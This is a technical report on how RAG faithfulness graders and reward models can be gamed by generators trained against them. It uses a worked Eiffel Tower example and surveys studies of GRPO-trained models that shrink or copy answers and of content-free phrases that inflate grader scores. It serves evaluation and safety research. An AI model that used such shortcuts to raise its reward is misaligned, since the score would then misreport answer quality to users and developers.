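# Whether learned faithfulness graders can be gamed by optimised generators

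## Faithfulness graders and what it means to optimise against them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages relevant to a question, and a language model writes an answer from a prompt that contains both the question and the passages. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) proposed the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* because language models stored facts in their parameters but had only a limited ability to access them and use them precisely. Search engines and assistants now use RAG, but their longer answers still often make claims that the sources do not support, as Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Copying Is Not Grounding*.

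A faithfulness grader is a learned model meant to catch such claims by scoring how well the passages support an answer. Developers use these scores to compare systems, to choose which answer a user sees, and to train the generator, meaning the model or pipeline that writes the answer. The last two uses optimise for the score, which can then rise without the answers getting better.

### A running example

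| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | How tall is the Eiffel Tower, and when did it open? |
| Height passage | With its aerials, the Eiffel Tower reaches 330 metres. Its square base measures 125 metres on each side. |
| Opening passage | Workers began the foundations in January 1887. The tower opened on 15 May 1889, during that year's World's Fair. |
| Answer | The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. It opened on 15 May 1889. It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930. |

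The passages support the height and the opening date. Neither passage mentions a record, so the sentence about 1930 is unsupported. A grader that reports the share of supported sentences should give this answer two thirds, or 0.67.

### Faithfulness and factual accuracy

The sentence about 1930 is true, although the supplied passages don't support it. The tower held the record until the Chrysler Building overtook it that year. Faithfulness concerns only whether the passages support the answer, not whether the answer is factually accurate. A sentence can therefore also be faithful and false. If the height passage contained a misprint that gave 350 metres, and the answer repeated it, a faithfulness grader that passed the sentence would be working correctly.

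*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) formalises the difference for answers that a labeller compares with a reference text $R$. On the faithfulness criterion, an answer fails if it contains any claim $c$ for which $R$ gives insufficient evidence ($R \not\models c$). On the factual criterion, it fails only if $R$ contradicts a claim ($R \models \neg c$) or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. The verdicts agree on a correct bare answer, on a correct answer with a false detail added, and on a wrong answer. They differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, as in the 1930 sentence. The scheme treats the reference as reliable. Retrieved passages may not be, so in RAG an error in the passage, such as the misprint, can also make the verdicts differ.

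The distinction matters when reading a published "hallucination rate". Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then ran language models as judges on the same answers. For most pairings of judge and generator, changing the prompt's criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness brought the judge's labels closer to the human ones. The same model can therefore grade either faithfulness or factual correctness, depending on the prompt.

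Faithfulness also doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for companies, notes that a response can be faithful but incorrect when it admits to missing evidence and leaves an answerable question unanswered. But *MedAgent-R1* (2026), a study of medical question answering, describes models that were rewarded only for correct final answers and learned to retrieve evidence, then ignore it and guess from what they had memorised. This is one good reason to include faithfulness in the reward.

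### Why people use a learned grader

A person with the two passages could check the example answer in under a minute, but training needs far more checks than people can supply. A run that samples eight answers to each of 10,000 questions produces 80,000 answers to score, and a developer will want to repeat the run with other settings.

Small trained checkers, reward models and prompted general-purpose language models all serve as faithfulness graders. *Averaging Bias* (2026) prints a typical prompt for grading summaries. The model receives a source document and one sentence from the summary, and must return 1 if the document supports every factual claim in the sentence and 0 otherwise, including when in doubt. A phrase with no factual content, such as "In summary," gets a 1. That last rule is harmless in a one-off evaluation, but a generator trained on the score would get the same reward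 for an empty sentence as for an informative, supported one.

*RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives one measure of how well such graders do on ordinary answers. To avoid the cost and slowness of human annotation, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini compare pairs of answers on hallucination, comprehensiveness, verbosity and attribution. Human annotators judged 300 of the pairs and agreed with o3-mini 81% of the time. When shown its own earlier verdicts and asked to reconsider, o3-mini kept 97.3% of them, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy because a judge with a stable bias would also repeat itself. The researchers then trained a reward model on about 35,000 such verdicts and used it to select answers for fine-tuning a generator. Two models, o3-mini and the reward model, therefore stood between the generator and any human reader.

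The grader's score is a proxy for the true quality that people want. Researchers can only estimate true quality, using human labels or a reference stronger than the grader. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found human labels too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and treated the smaller models' scores as the proxy.

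### How a generator comes to be optimised against a grader

Optimisation against a grader doesn't require training. In best-of-n selection, the system samples n answers to a question and keeps the one the grader scores highest. The generator's weights don't change, but the grader's scores determine which answer the user sees. Filtering for quality control also selects on the proxy score. A team sets a minimum score, discards any answer below it and has the generator try again. The selection is stronger if the retry prompt identifies the sentence that failed.

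A developer can also build this selection into the model through rejection sampling. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes sampling perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keeping the best-scoring ones and fine-tuning the model on them.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works from pairs. The grader scores two answers to the same question, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen answer $y_c$, the other the rejected answer $y_r$. Training then minimises

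$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ gives the probability of an answer under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how the method trades preference against staying close to the start. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In the Eiffel Tower case, the answer without its 1930 sentence scores 1 and the full answer 0.67, so the shorter version is the chosen one. In its basic form DPO uses the grader only once, to label a fixed set of pairs before training starts.

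Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses the grader throughout. At each step the current generator samples a group of answers to a question and the grader scores them all. Each answer then receives an advantage, its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Here is a group of four for the Eiffel Tower question, with the share of supported sentences as the score:

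| Sampled answer | Supported sentences | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, opening date, 1930 record | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −0.30 |
| Height and opening date only | 2 of 2 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| One sentence copied from the opening passage, no height | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | +0.90 |
| Height, then two unsupported sentences on Gustave Eiffel's career | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.51 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.276. Training raises the probability of the answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. The copied sentence in the table has the same advantage as the complete answer, even though it leaves out half of what the user asked. Every word of an answer shares the answer's advantage, so the update lowers the probability of the two good sentences in the top row along with the bad one.

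Dividing by the standard deviation also means that if three answers score the same and one scores slightly higher, the higher-scoring answer's advantage is about +1.73, however small the difference. With a grader that returns fine-grained scores, a tiny amount of grader noise can therefore produce a full-sized update. The generator samples new answers after the update, so the grader keeps scoring answers from a model that its own scores have shaped.

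Practitioners measure how far optimisation has moved the generator using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its output distribution and that of the starting model. To estimate it, they sample answers from the optimised generator, take the logarithm of each answer's probability under that generator, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the starting model, and average the results. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. If each of the optimised generator's answers is ten times as probable as it was under the starting model, the divergence is $\log 10$, about 2.3. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues compute it directly as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for n = 4 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. GRPO's standard objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence as a penalty to keep the generator close to the starting model.

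### Ordinary error and the error that optimisation finds

An agreement rate such as Zhang and colleagues' 81% is an average over the answers that generators happened to write. Optimisation changes which answers count. Even if a grader's mistakes were pure chance, choosing the top score would favour answers on which the grader had erred upwards. Gao and colleagues work out the simplest case, in which the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. The expected gain in true quality is then the gain in proxy score multiplied by

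$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{quality}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. Optimisation does no harm in this model, because true quality always rises with the score. In the experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, so this kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

A systematic error behaves differently, because optimisation can amplify it even when it is too rare to show up in testing. If a grader gives full marks to some odd kind of worthless sentence, and the generator produces such a sentence in one of every thousand answers, a test set of 300 typical answers would most likely contain none. The flaw would then not affect the grader's measured accuracy. Best-of-4 sampling would produce at least one such answer on 0.4% of questions, and best-of-1,000 on 63%. Under GRPO, a single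 sample is enough to start reinforcing the flaw, because the worthless answer outscores the rest of its group and training makes it more likely to appear in the next round.

Gaming, also known as reward hacking, means raising the proxy score in ways that leave true quality unchanged or lower it. A shortcut is a specific way of doing this. Neither term implies intent, since the training procedure reinforces whatever scores well. Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, with GRPO, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. On ASQA, a set of questions that call for long answers, the score rose from 87.1 to 98.9, while exact match, which checks for the expected short answers, fell from 45.5 to 27.6. The average answer shrank from 74 words to 14.

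Lambert distinguishes this kind of failure from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training questions and badly on new ones, so testing it on new questions reveals the problem. But a generator that games its grader can score just as well on new questions if the same grader marks the answers. Detecting this requires a different measure of quality, which can be human labels, a task metric such as exact match, or a grader that was not used to train the generator or select its answers.

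The first question is therefore whether generators optimised against faithfulness graders game them, and by which shortcuts. The second is whether another grader from the same model family would detect this. "Family" can mean the same pretraining run, the same base model or just the same developer. Any of these might give two graders the same blind spot, so that an answer one wrongly passes would also get past the other. Pham and colleagues trained against Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and took their main error measure from Gemma-4-31B, a model from a different family. However, they counted supported sentences with MiniCheck-Flan-T5-Large, which never scored an answer in training but belongs to the same MiniCheck line as the training grader.

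## How automated graders score grounding and factual accuracy

A faithfulness grader has to reduce an answer to one number. Some graders judge the answer as a whole, while others judge each sentence or claim and combine the verdicts with a formula. Once a generator is trained on the score, the formula matters as much as the accuracy of the verdicts, because the generator is not penalised for neglecting a quality that the formula leaves out.

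### Entailment models and small trained checkers

The earliest of these designs grew out of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. AlignScore, from 2023, is typical. As *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes it, the method cuts the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (word pieces) and the answer into sentences. A small language model, RoBERTa, then reads every pairing of a chunk with a sentence and estimates the probability that the two align. AlignScore keeps the best probability for each of the $m$ sentences and averages them:

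$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\, p(\text{aligned} \mid \text{chunk}_j, \text{sentence}_i).$$

If the three sentences of the Eiffel Tower answer had best probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.06, the answer would score 0.67.

MiniCheck (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) has largely replaced AlignScore in this line of work. It scores a sentence against one document at a time and counts the sentence as supported if at least one document gives a score above 0.5. Otherwise the sentence counts as unsupported, whether the documents contradict it or never mention what it claims.

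The main advance was in the training data. Older checkers tended to overlook one fact among several in a sentence. The researchers therefore had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact in a claim could be inferred only by combining two sentences. GPT-4 then rewrote each document without one sentence from a pair, so that the document no longer supported the claim. They fine-tuned a 770-million-parameter model on 14,000 of these synthetic examples and 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

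The checker's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences) was 74.7% on a collection of ten human-labelled datasets, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore. Checking all 13,000 test sentences cost 24 cents, compared with $107 for GPT-4. At that price, a developer can afford to check every sampled answer in a training run, as Pham and colleagues did with a later 7-billion-parameter version of the checker.

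Taking the best single document can fail a faithful sentence that combines sources. "The 330-metre tower opened on 15 May 1889" draws on both Eiffel Tower passages, so if the checker reads them separately, neither supports the whole sentence and it fails. A sentence copied from one passage passes. Tang and colleagues point out that joining the documents into one input would solve this, though their datasets didn't require it. A developer who trains on the score should check whether the documents are joined, because scoring them separately discourages the generator from combining sources.

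The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the RAG software company Vectara, compares the source with the entire answer, rather than splitting the answer up, and returns one score between 0 and 1. According to Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the model family powers the Factual Consistency Score in the company's product. For its public leaderboard, Vectara has each language model summarise a set of unpublished articles and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. By May 2026 the set had grown to more than 7,700 articles and the grader was HHEM-2.3, according to dev.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. The downloadable version, HHEM-2.1-Open, may give different scores.

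Giving a whole text a single score works much better when the text is short. Zhang, Wang and Meng (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, found that HHEM was 76.9% accurate on question answering but 55.8% accurate on summaries, where it caught only 32% of the hallucinated ones. They argue that most sentences in a faulty summary are correct, which keeps the overall score high. When they scored smaller segments and failed a summary if any segment scored low, they caught 54% of the hallucinated summaries but wrongly failed 31% of the good ones, up from 21%.

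HHEM's hallucination rate also doesn't measure how much a summary contains. Zhang, Wang and Meng list answer rate and average summary length among the leaderboard's metrics, which would help a reader notice a model that earns a low hallucination rate by refusing or by writing very little. A team that uses the HHEM score alone as a filter or a reward doesn't have those metrics to reveal the problem.

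### Splitting an answer into claims

Sentences are uneven units. If the Eiffel Tower answer packed its three facts into one sentence, a sentence checker would score it 0 out of 1 instead of 2 out of 3. RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit from 2023, deals with this by having a language model first break the answer into claims and then decide, for each claim, whether the passages support it:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims the passages support}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}.$$

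Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *RAG-Zeval* that many RAG evaluation tools now share this pattern. If a ground-truth answer replaces the passages, the same fraction measures correctness.

Li, Li and colleagues tested RAGAS on WikiEval, where the task is to pick the more faithful of two answers. With GPT-4o as its language model, RAGAS scored 94%, counting ties as half correct. The answers were easy to tell apart because ChatGPT had written one in each pair with the Wikipedia text and the other without it. Even ROUGE-L, which only measures overlapping word sequences, scored 90%. The researchers' own evaluator, a 7-billion-parameter model that splits the answer, quotes evidence and judges in a single pass, scored 99%. They trained it with GRPO to rank answers by how well the text supported them.

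Splitting a text into claims requires many more checks and doesn't reliably make the verdicts more accurate. FActScore, an influential 2023 measure of factual accuracy, breaks a biography into atomic facts, checks each against Wikipedia and reports the share supported. Tang and colleagues note that a biography of 110 to 150 words yields 26 to 41 facts, which means 130 to 205 checks if each fact is compared with five documents. In their tests, splitting sentences into facts raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6% but lowered their best checker's from 74.7% to 73.3%. Splitting does let developers give partial credit and see which claim failed.

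FActScore checks claims against Wikipedia instead of the supplied passages, so it would count the sentence about 1930 as supported and give the Eiffel Tower answer 3 out of 3, whereas RAGAS would give it 2 out of 3.

Both fractions are blind to how much the answer says: one supported claim and nothing else scores 1. VeriScore, from 2024, adds a term for quantity. It extracts only claims that someone could verify, leaving out opinions and advice, and checks them against web search results. If $S$ of the $C$ extracted claims have support, and $K$ is the typical number of claims for that kind of question, then

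$$P = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With $K = 10$, an answer that makes one supported claim scores 0.18 and an answer that makes ten scores 1. The formula rewards more supported claims without requiring them to be relevant, so ten true statements about Gustave Eiffel's bridges would also score 1 on a question about the height of the Eiffel Tower.

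### Prompted judges and FACTS Grounding

A general-purpose language model can also grade grounding with only a prompt. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives the judge a trusted reference and a claim, and tells it to reply "true" if the claim is fully consistent with the reference and "false" otherwise. In a second condition, the judge receives only the claim and must assess its factual accuracy using what it learned in training.

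Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses prompted judges to grade whole answers. It has 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens that the model must base its answer on. A judge passes an answer only if the document supports every claim that needs support. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that each judge passes, averaged across the judges.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three judges from different developers (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), because models tend to favour their own outputs. It tested seven prompts on each judge, and GPT-4o's strictness varied with the prompt. With a prompt that asked for a verdict on the response as a whole, GPT-4o passed 94% of the ungrounded responses. With one that asked for output in JSON, a structured data format, it passed 32%. Adding an instruction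 to double-check reduced this to 18%, but GPT-4o then failed 39% of the properly grounded responses.

The current version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), dates from December 2025. It kept the requests, revised the prompt and replaced the panel with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. On 320 answers that people had rated, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human verdict 76% of the time and GPT-5 72%. About 79% of those answers were grounded, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed more often than either. The team therefore chose its judges by macro-F1, which gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight. The published precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded answers and that GPT-5, the stricter judge, passed 22, about a third.

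An answer can also pass if it contains almost no information. Asked for the main reasons revenue fell, a model could reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." A financial report would support that reply, but the reply is useless because it gives no specific reasons. Cheng and colleagues describe such evasion as a way to "hack" the metric. The two judges therefore also decide whether each answer sufficiently addresses the request, and an answer that doesn't counts as inaccurate. This catches the emptiest answers, but because the test is yes-or-no, an answer just complete enough to pass scores as well as a thorough one.

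Gemini 2.5 Pro led the December 2025 results with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. The second- and third-place models were the judges themselves. Self-preference may have helped them, but some models that shared a developer with a judge scored much lower, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with 50.0% and o3 with 36.2%. Half of the requests are private. Kaggle, Google's data science platform, holds them and runs the tests (Google DeepMind, 2025), which makes it harder for a developer to tune a model to the questions.

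Vectara's researchers have also moved towards prompted judges. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes FaithJudge, which gives the judge examples of hallucinations that people have labelled in other models' responses to the same source. It agrees with human raters notably more than earlier automated methods do. Since it needs labelled responses for every source, it suits a fixed benchmark better than a filter on live questions.

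### Checking for key facts

Nugget-based grading, unlike the fractions described so far, depends on what a good answer should contain. It uses a list of key facts, or nuggets, usually written as questions with acceptable answers. Mayfield and colleagues set out a framework of this kind, called ARGUE, in *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024). It measures recall over the nuggets and precision over the report's sentences. AutoARGUE uses a language model to do the grading through a series of eight yes-or-no judgements, according to *DoGMaTiQ* (2026).

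*Insider Knowledge* (2026) uses AutoARGUE with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge and reports four measures. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the Eiffel Tower answer, with the height and the opening date as the two nuggets. The answer's first sentence is assumed to cite the height passage, and the other two the opening passage.

| Measure | Formula | Eiffel Tower answer |
|---|---|---|
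| Nugget recall | covered nuggets / gold nuggets | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| Nugget density | covered nuggets / sentences | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Relevant sentences | sentences with nuggets / all sentences | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| Citation support | supported citations / citations | 2/3 = 0.67 |

If the writer deletes the citation from the sentence about 1930, citation support rises to 2/2, although the sentence is no better supported than before. Sentence support, a measure in the *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), avoids this problem by dividing by all the report's sentences. The track, a shared evaluation of systems that write reports from multilingual documents, also credits a nugget only if the cited documents support it, and only once even if the report repeats it. According to *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), ARGUE can also credit a report for correctly saying that the documents don't answer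 a nugget question.

Nugget recall doesn't measure anything that isn't on the list. Adding ten invented sentences to the Eiffel Tower answer would lower its nugget density but leave its recall at 1.00. The list is also a bottleneck, since AutoARGUE's published results relied on handwritten nuggets. *DoGMaTiQ* generates nuggets automatically. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) builds the generator itself around nuggets and keeps a separate handmade list for evaluation.

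### The running example under three designs

The next table shows how three of these designs score the four sampled answers from the GRPO example and one vague answer. We assume the graders make no mistakes, so any disagreement between the designs comes from their formulas.

| Answer | Share of supported sentences | FACTS Grounding, before the check for evasion | Nugget recall |
|---|---|---|---|
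| Height, opening date, 1930 record | 0.67 | Fail | 1.00 |
| Height and opening date only | 1.00 | Pass | 1.00 |
| One sentence copied from the opening passage, no height | 1.00 | Pass | 0.50 |
| Height, then two unsupported sentences on Eiffel's career | 0.33 | Fail | 0.50 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is a very tall structure that opened in the nineteenth century." | 1.00 | Pass | 0.00 |

The original answer gets two thirds and a fail on the two measures of grounding, and full marks on nugget recall. A user would probably prefer it to the vague answer, even though the vague answer scores higher on both measures of grounding. The third and fourth answers have the same nugget recall, although one is entirely faithful and two thirds of the other is unsupported. Only nugget recall ranks the short, complete answer in the second row above the copied sentence and the vague answer.

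*MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) treats faithfulness to the retrieved passages, appropriateness to the question, naturalness and completeness as separate qualities. Its annotators wrote reference answers for conversations with a RAG system, and each answer had to meet all four criteria. Several automated metrics correlated with human ratings, but many did not.

### Reward models trained for RAG

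A reward model takes in the question, the passages and an answer, and returns a single number that is meant to reflect several qualities at once. The number has no fixed meaning. Training only asks that the better answer of a pair, $a_c$, should score higher than the worse one, $a_r$. For question $q$ and passages $p$, the usual loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(q, p, a_c) - r(q, p, a_r)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Everything then depends on how the pairs were chosen.

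Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues built 4,000 training pairs from search questions for *RAGferee* (2025). DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, labelled candidate answers from several other models. The preferred answer had to address the question and agree with the passages, and the rejected one failed to do one of these. If the passages didn't contain the answer, the preferred response said so and the rejected one tried to answer anyway. The researchers balanced which models supplied the preferred and rejected answers, so that the reward model couldn't simply learn to recognise a writing style.

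Coman and colleagues' best model, with 24 billion parameters, ranked 75.2% of pairs correctly on ContextualJudgeBench, a test of judging answers against supplied text, where guessing gives 50%. The best general-purpose reward model of the same type scored 59.7%. On questions that the passages couldn't answer, the scores were 81.6% and 23.2%. The general-purpose model therefore usually scored an unfounded answer above a refusal, and a generator trained on its scores would learn to make things up. The two models were almost level at judging the completeness of answers to questions, at 65.6% and 64.4%, possibly because the training pairs contrasted answers that addressed the question with answers that didn't, but never a thorough answer with a barely adequate one. Removing the passages from training lowered overall accuracy to 56.9%.

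Zhang and colleagues used o3-mini to label their RAG-Reward dataset, prompting it to give hallucination and comprehensiveness more weight than verbosity and attribution, so a wordy answer without hallucinations could win. The resulting reward model agreed with the labels on over 80% of held-out pairs, against 75.9% for the best existing reward model they tried. But o3-mini had labelled the held-out pairs as well, so the figure measures how well the reward model imitates o3-mini, including its errors.

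### How accurate graders are on ordinary answers

Graders made considerable errors in tests from 2025 and 2026, even before anyone optimised against them. *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 reward models on 1,485 pairs of RAG answers, covering citations, conflicting documents, reasoning across several documents and questions that the documents couldn't answer. The best model, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, chose correctly 78.3% of the time. The pairs were probably clearer than average, because the researchers discarded answers that four commercial language models rated inconsistently.

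The HaluCheck results in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggest that judging faithfulness can be harder than spotting false facts. The researchers planted errors in encyclopedia passages and question-answer texts, and separately in records of AI agents, where an agent might misreport what a tool had returned. Half of the test items contained an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on about 84% of the factual texts, while most of the other 13 models scored between 50% and 70%. On the agent records, which a judge must check against the context instead of its own knowledge, the best result was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Planted errors may differ from the ones generators actually make, so these figures don't directly show how often judges would err on RAG answers.

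Specialised detectors don't clearly beat a well-prompted language model judge. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) introduces TRIVIA+, a human-annotated RAG benchmark on which popular detectors had substantial room for improvement and a basic judge was competitive with them. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including methods that read the generator's token probabilities or internal activations. The best detector depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers. Access to the model's internals raised the best scores but didn't make detectors reliable across settings. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, and the researchers excluded those in which a model abstained, so the rankings don't show how well detectors handle a generator that learns to refuse.

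Accuracy on such tests gives some indication of how useful a grader will be for optimisation. Jin and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark and the quality of the answers it picked in best-of-n sampling. This supports starting with an accurate grader, although best-of-n only chooses among answers from an unchanged generator.

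## Testing a grader with edited answers before training on it

A grader that is accurate on ordinary answers may still give high scores to odd ones. To check for this without training anything, a developer can take answers the grader has already scored, edit them in ways that shouldn't raise their scores, and have the grader score them again. If adding "This answer is consistent with the passages" raises the score of the Eiffel Tower answer, a generator trained on that grader could learn to add the sentence too.

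### Empty phrases and borrowed sentences

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024, revised 2025), Ramprasad and Wallace ran this kind of test on six graders of summaries. QuestEval generates questions and compares the answers, and SummaC-Conv is an entailment model. UniEval, AlignScore and a Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck are small trained graders. The sixth was GPT-4o-mini with a grading prompt.

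To find phrases that might inflate scores, the researchers looked for word pairs that were unusually common in the summaries each grader scored highest, which led them to the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence to assert that the summary is faithful: "The summary entails the information the document discusses." Neither phrase contains a fact from the source.

On SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which score from 0 to 1, the phrases alone scored on average more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. This gain was often larger than the score gap between summaries by small models, such as Llama-7B, and large ones, such as GPT-4. Adding the phrases barely changed GPT-4o-mini's scores.

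The table gives one example for each of the four graders. Ramprasad and Wallace picked these examples because they were striking, so the increases are larger than average. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Grader | Summary alone | Phrase alone | Summary plus phrase | Mean of summary and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
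| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score matches the mean of the separate scores for the original sentence and the empty phrase. MiniCheck may therefore have given the original sentence the same low score as before, with the near-perfect score for the empty phrase raising the average. If so, a developer could fix the problem by leaving sentences without factual claims out of the average. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv gave combined scores well above the mean, so averaging doesn't fully explain their increases.

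A second experiment used summaries that people had marked as inconsistent with their source and then minimally corrected. The researchers compared each correction's effect on the score with that of harmless edits by a GPT-4 model, such as paraphrasing, simplifying or reordering. They also had the model add an irrelevant sentence from the source to the faulty summary. On most of the graders, but not QuestEval or GPT-4o-mini, the added sentence often raised the score at least as much as the correction did, even though the error remained.

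If the score is the share of supported sentences, copying a sentence from the source can raise it even when the grader judges every sentence correctly. Adding "Its square base measures 125 metres on each side" to the Eiffel Tower answer raises its score from 2/3 to 3/4. The added sentence is faithful but doesn't help the user. Generators also learn to copy in this way during training.

One objection is that these graders were not built to score summaries ending in "the document discusses", so a strange result is little evidence about normal use. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that people usually present such graders as able to score any pair of document and summary, so it is unclear what would count as a normal input. Their reply is even stronger when the score is used as a reward, because training moves the generator towards whatever scores well, including text no person would write.

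Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) ran similar tests on newer graders in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, applying seven edits to summaries of stories, legal judgments and scientific papers. The graders included Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Pham and colleagues used as a reward. Paraphrasing, simplifying, shortening and changing vocabulary moved its average score by no more than 0.03. Adding a source sentence raised the score from 0.32 to 0.39 on the scientific papers but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.78 on the legal judgments. The same addition raised AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores on all three sets. The researchers didn't test content-free phrases, so how the newer MiniCheck responds to them remains unknown.

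The largest change came from edits that used negation to reword statements and were supposed to preserve their meaning. On the legal judgments, these edits cut Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's score from 0.84 to 0.40. Some of that drop was probably correct, because GPT-4o, which made the edits, sometimes reversed the meaning. In one published example, it changed "neural solvers learn from observations" to "neural solvers do not learn from observations".

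Reward models have the same kind of weakness. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, rewrites the models' inputs in ways that preserve either the meaning or the correct ranking of two answers. After these rewrites, some leading models ranked the answers less accurately than chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one hard set of chat questions. These were general-purpose reward models, not graders of grounding.

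### Judges that grade from memory

GPT-4o-mini resisted the empty phrases, but it didn't always base its scores on the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with claims from Wikipedia and false versions of them, each paired with an article that supported it. In the running example, if an altered article gives the Eiffel Tower's opening year as 1899, a summary with 1899 is supported and one with 1889 is not. When the article contradicted what the model had learned in training, the model scored the true but unsupported summary higher in about 3% of cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2%.

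Other judges have done much worse on a related task. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (*Judging Against the Reference*, 2026) asked 13 models to mark answers to short questions against a reference answer, which the researchers had sometimes replaced with a wrong one. The models were supposed to follow the reference either way. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and from 99.1% to 77.1% when it was a plausible one. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets.

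The judges' knowledge seems to be the cause. When the replacement matched what a judge already believed, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. Larger models weren't consistently better, but the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost at most 13.8 points of accuracy, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. Prompting GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference helped but didn't solve the problem. Asking it to reason step by step increased its accuracy loss on the science questions with random replacements from 48.7 points to 66.2.

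Random replacements can be absurd, such as naming someone who never played football in answer to a question about a goalkeeper. Lee and colleagues also caution that their findings may not carry over to checking claims against documents. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested that task more directly in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*. They asked language models to label a claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and to cite the sentences they relied on. They then deleted those sentences and asked again, over several rounds. Off-the-shelf models often kept their original verdict and cited an unrelated sentence or none at all. A model can be right to keep its verdict after one deletion if the document states the fact twice, but this becomes less likely with each round.

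Deng and colleagues reduced the problem through training. They showed a model each claim twice, once with the evidence and once without it, and taught it to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. Its verdicts then depended more on the evidence than a standard fine-tuned model's did.

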